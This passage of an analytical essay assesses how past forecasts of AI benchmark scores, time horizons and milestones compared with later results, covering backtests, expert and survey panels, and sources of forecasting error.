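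Thresholds for the pace of progress have similar problems. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval includes values above and below the threshold, so the measurement alone can't show whether it has been crossed. METR also compared against a relatively slow earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest one.

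The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by defining its milestones as choices a company would make. These definitions describe a real capability directly, but no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers as an experiment. OpenAI's question to its staff comes closest to a measurement. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be worth more to a company than its entire human research staff. The median answer so far is 40% of headcount, for the advantage over GPT-5.2. If AI companies regularly asked the question with no AI as the comparison, forecasters could extrapolate the answers to the milestone itself instead of guessing which time horizon corresponds to it.

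## How past extrapolations turned out

In a backtest, researchers already know the results, so they can keep adjusting a method until it fits. A forecast published in advance is a harder test because nobody can change it once the results come in. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods, then used one to forecast how AI agents would score at the start of 2026.

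### Six methods in a backtest

Each method predicts a model's benchmark score from its training compute or release date. The two direct methods fit an S-curve from that input to the score. The other four fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score.

One of the measures is PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores from Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings never saturate, but they are meaningful only relative to those of other models on the site.

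The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. Pimpale and colleagues split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points. This measure gives large misses extra weight.

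| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute with either capability measure, probably because algorithms also improve over time. The error of 19.7 points seems to come mainly from predicting Elo ratings from compute. When the researchers used the models' actual ratings, the error across all models was 8.0 points.

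The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since each test period had few frontier models. Some periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### Forecasts for January 2026

For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method came second in the backtest, but nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. They predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, on the security challenges in Cybench, and on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the model's starting code and 1 is a human expert's score.

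SWE-bench Verified and Cybench each got two forecasts. The low forecast assumed a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and the high one assumed the best published scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. This table shows the high trend forecast for each benchmark except RE-Bench, which had only one trend forecast.

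| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The root-mean-square error across the two was 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. The forecast was far too low on RE-Bench. METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models whose scores went into the fit, so the trend line probably started too low. The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 is also somewhat uncertain, because it covers only five of the seven problems.

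The low forecasts did worse. Pimpale and colleagues expected 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent in February 2026, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. Simple scaffolds have improved too, so better models don't explain all of the 24-point error. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the data came almost entirely from models without o1-style reasoning.

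They also predicted that models with the best scaffolds would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, a month later than predicted.

That is a very good result for a forecast made a year ahead, but some of it may be luck. OpenAI's audit suggested that flawed tasks limit legitimate scores to about 84%, in which case a model needs some memorized solutions to reach 90%. Epoch AI is less worried. It puts the error rate at 5 to 10% and notes that at least one model has solved 87% of the problems in Epoch's own tests.

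### The survey forecasters

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey medians were within four points of the trend forecasts, and the trend forecasts were slightly closer to the actual results on both. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench. It also covered FrontierMath and OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60% and the result was 72.6%, while the median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

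The median FrontierMath forecast depended heavily on when people answered the survey. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, which raised the overall median.

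These forecasters weren't typical experts. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Based on the few dozen written explanations that forecasters gave, Epoch AI guesses that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

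### Two forecasts of time horizons

On January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Going from 5 to 12 hours is 1.3 doublings, more than half of the 2.3 Cotra had expected for the whole year. Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

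METR's November tests put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess is currently too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks in November, and a newer model could still have a longer horizon. But Cotra may have overreacted to one surprising model when she raised her estimate in March.

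Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, seems to have made a similar mistake in the other direction. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he predicted a doubling every 170 days for about two years. He expected slower growth than the 135-day doubling he had calculated for 2025 up to then because he suspected o3 had been a one-time jump. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

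On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every 170 days from there, as Greenblatt forecast, it would have reached about 7.5 hours in February 2026 and 18 hours in September. METR's estimates were 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and a work week for GPT-6 Astra, respectively. Greenblatt would have been closer if he had extended the 135-day doubling time.

He reversed his update in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where he puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. He had also expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks they are about 20 times as long.

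### Where "AI 2027" ran ahead

The "AI 2027" scenario of April 2025 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so models made about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also predicted 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, when OpenAI's Operator had 38%, according to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025). The best OSWorld score passed 65% by the end of the year.

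Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, but that graph contained an error.

The same problem affects their overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace, which is an average across categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about compute.

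### Expert panels

Expert forecasts of benchmark scores were already too low in 2021. That August, Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022 and didn't expect 52% until 2025, but the best score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% for the same date, and the best score was 67.5%.

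The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed.

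One reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the standard error is 12 points. The score is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5.2's ability, but it still counts for the forecast because the forecast question is about the highest score on any set of problems.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer and LEAP panelist, compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

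His own forecasts were also too low. In 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was already 94% in September 2026. Some of that rise may come from Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June.

The institute's own data give less support to his ranking of superforecasters and experts. In LEAP, the two groups gave similar answers to most questions, though experts tended to expect more progress when they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022, although these also covered topics like climate change and pandemics. Both groups underestimated AI scores, and their errors were much larger than the difference between their forecasts.

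One of Todd's examples is from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, but validating the solution could take several years.

Other experts had expected this sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A confirmed solution from 2026 would suggest that the experts gave too little weight to early dates, though it wouldn't prove their estimate wrong. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

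### Rises that no early fit could date

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the visual puzzles. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1%, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which has models explore unfamiliar interactive environments, rose even faster. Frontier models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which is the fair comparison with the March scores, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

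A curve fitted in March couldn't have predicted when this rise would happen, because nobody can estimate a curve's slope or midpoint from scores near zero. A forecaster could have borrowed the slope from ARC-AGI-2, where the log odds of the best score had risen by about 0.5 a month between May 2025 and February 2026. With that slope and a score of 1% in March, the forecast for November would have been about 40%, which is 30 points too low.

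Todd thinks he misread low scores in a similar way, because he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This is nearly right on a logistic curve, where the log odds rise by 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Going from 10% to 12%, also a gain of two points, raises them by only 0.2.

Repeated attempts can give some warning of rising scores once models solve a few problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the best score on a single run was 29%, but models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The single-run score could almost double if models became more reliable on problems they already solved sometimes. Repeated attempts would not have helped on ARC-AGI-3 in March, when models had hardly any successes.

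### How errors grow with distance

This table lists dated forecasts by how far ahead they looked.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified ("AI 2027") | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Passed by April 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold (Pimpale and colleagues) | Early 2025 | March 2026 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench (Pimpale and colleagues) | Early 2025 | December 2026 | Passed by the end of 2025 |
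| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold (Pimpale and colleagues) | Early 2025 | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 |
| 52% on MATH (Steinhardt's contest) | August 2021 | June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (LEAP experts) | Late 2025 | End of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent. The two nearest predicted dates were too early, one by a month and the other by up to about nine months. The others were too late, by about one year for RE-Bench and five years for LiveCodeBench Pro.

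The table exaggerates how fast errors grow because it leaves out forecasts for 2028 and 2030 that may still prove accurate or too early. A forecast for either year can have a result by now only if its predicted date was too late. Of the last four forecasts, only the MATH forecast's predicted date has passed.

There is also a mathematical reason for errors to grow. For a time horizon,

error in doublings = days ahead × (1/actual doubling time − 1/predicted doubling time)

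If the actual doubling time is 110 days rather than Greenblatt's 170, the predicted horizon is too short by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 5 after two years and 26 after four. The error in a predicted percentage score can't grow like this because scores have a ceiling, but the error in the predicted date of reaching a given score can.

### Trend lines against judgment

Choosing the right trend seems to matter more than choosing between a trend and an expert. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of roughly half an hour in August 2025. From there, the long-run trend of doubling every seven months gives 2.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the faster trend after 2024, doubling every four months, gives 8 hours. Todd says that most people expected about three hours by then, which is close to the long-run trend. He predicted six hours, and says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends.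 METR measured three hours in April.

The faster trend would have been the better choice each time, but that was hard to know in early 2025, when little data supported that trend. Judgment helped Cotra, whose forecast of 24 hours was closer to the result than the long-run trend was, but it hurt Greenblatt. The 421 survey forecasters did about as well as a fitted curve on two benchmarks and better on a third. These are too few cases to show whether judgment or extrapolation is generally better, though experts who ignore the trend altogether seem to do worst.

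### Which way the errors run

Most of the benchmark forecasts were too low. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an older tournament on the prediction site Metaculus had also underestimated benchmark progress. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at 32 milestones from an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

Forecasts have been too high for some work outside benchmarks. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original "AI 2027" scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Differences in tasks and human times account for some of this gap, as they do for METR's trend. But the survey forecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

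### Which forecasts get a score

The record of hits and misses depends on who compiles it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled so far came true. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 are among the misses. From this list alone, company leaders would seem to exaggerate wildly, but Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic.

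The State of AI Report (2026) avoids this problem by grading all 69 of its forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But a hit rate doesn't show whether the misses were too high or too low, and it depends on how bold the forecasts were.

Grading before the deadline also makes forecasters look too cautious. A forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in September, if a model scores 94%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd published his scores in October 2026, so some of the forecasts for that year could only have counted as too low or undecided. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines another prediction that is still undecided, Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

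The misses of 2025 and 2026 also share a cause. Reasoning models raised scores on math, programming and security tests at about the same time, so forecasters who didn't expect this guessed too low on all of them. A dozen such misses are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. If progress slowed, forecasters who had since switched to the faster trend would guess too high on most benchmarks.
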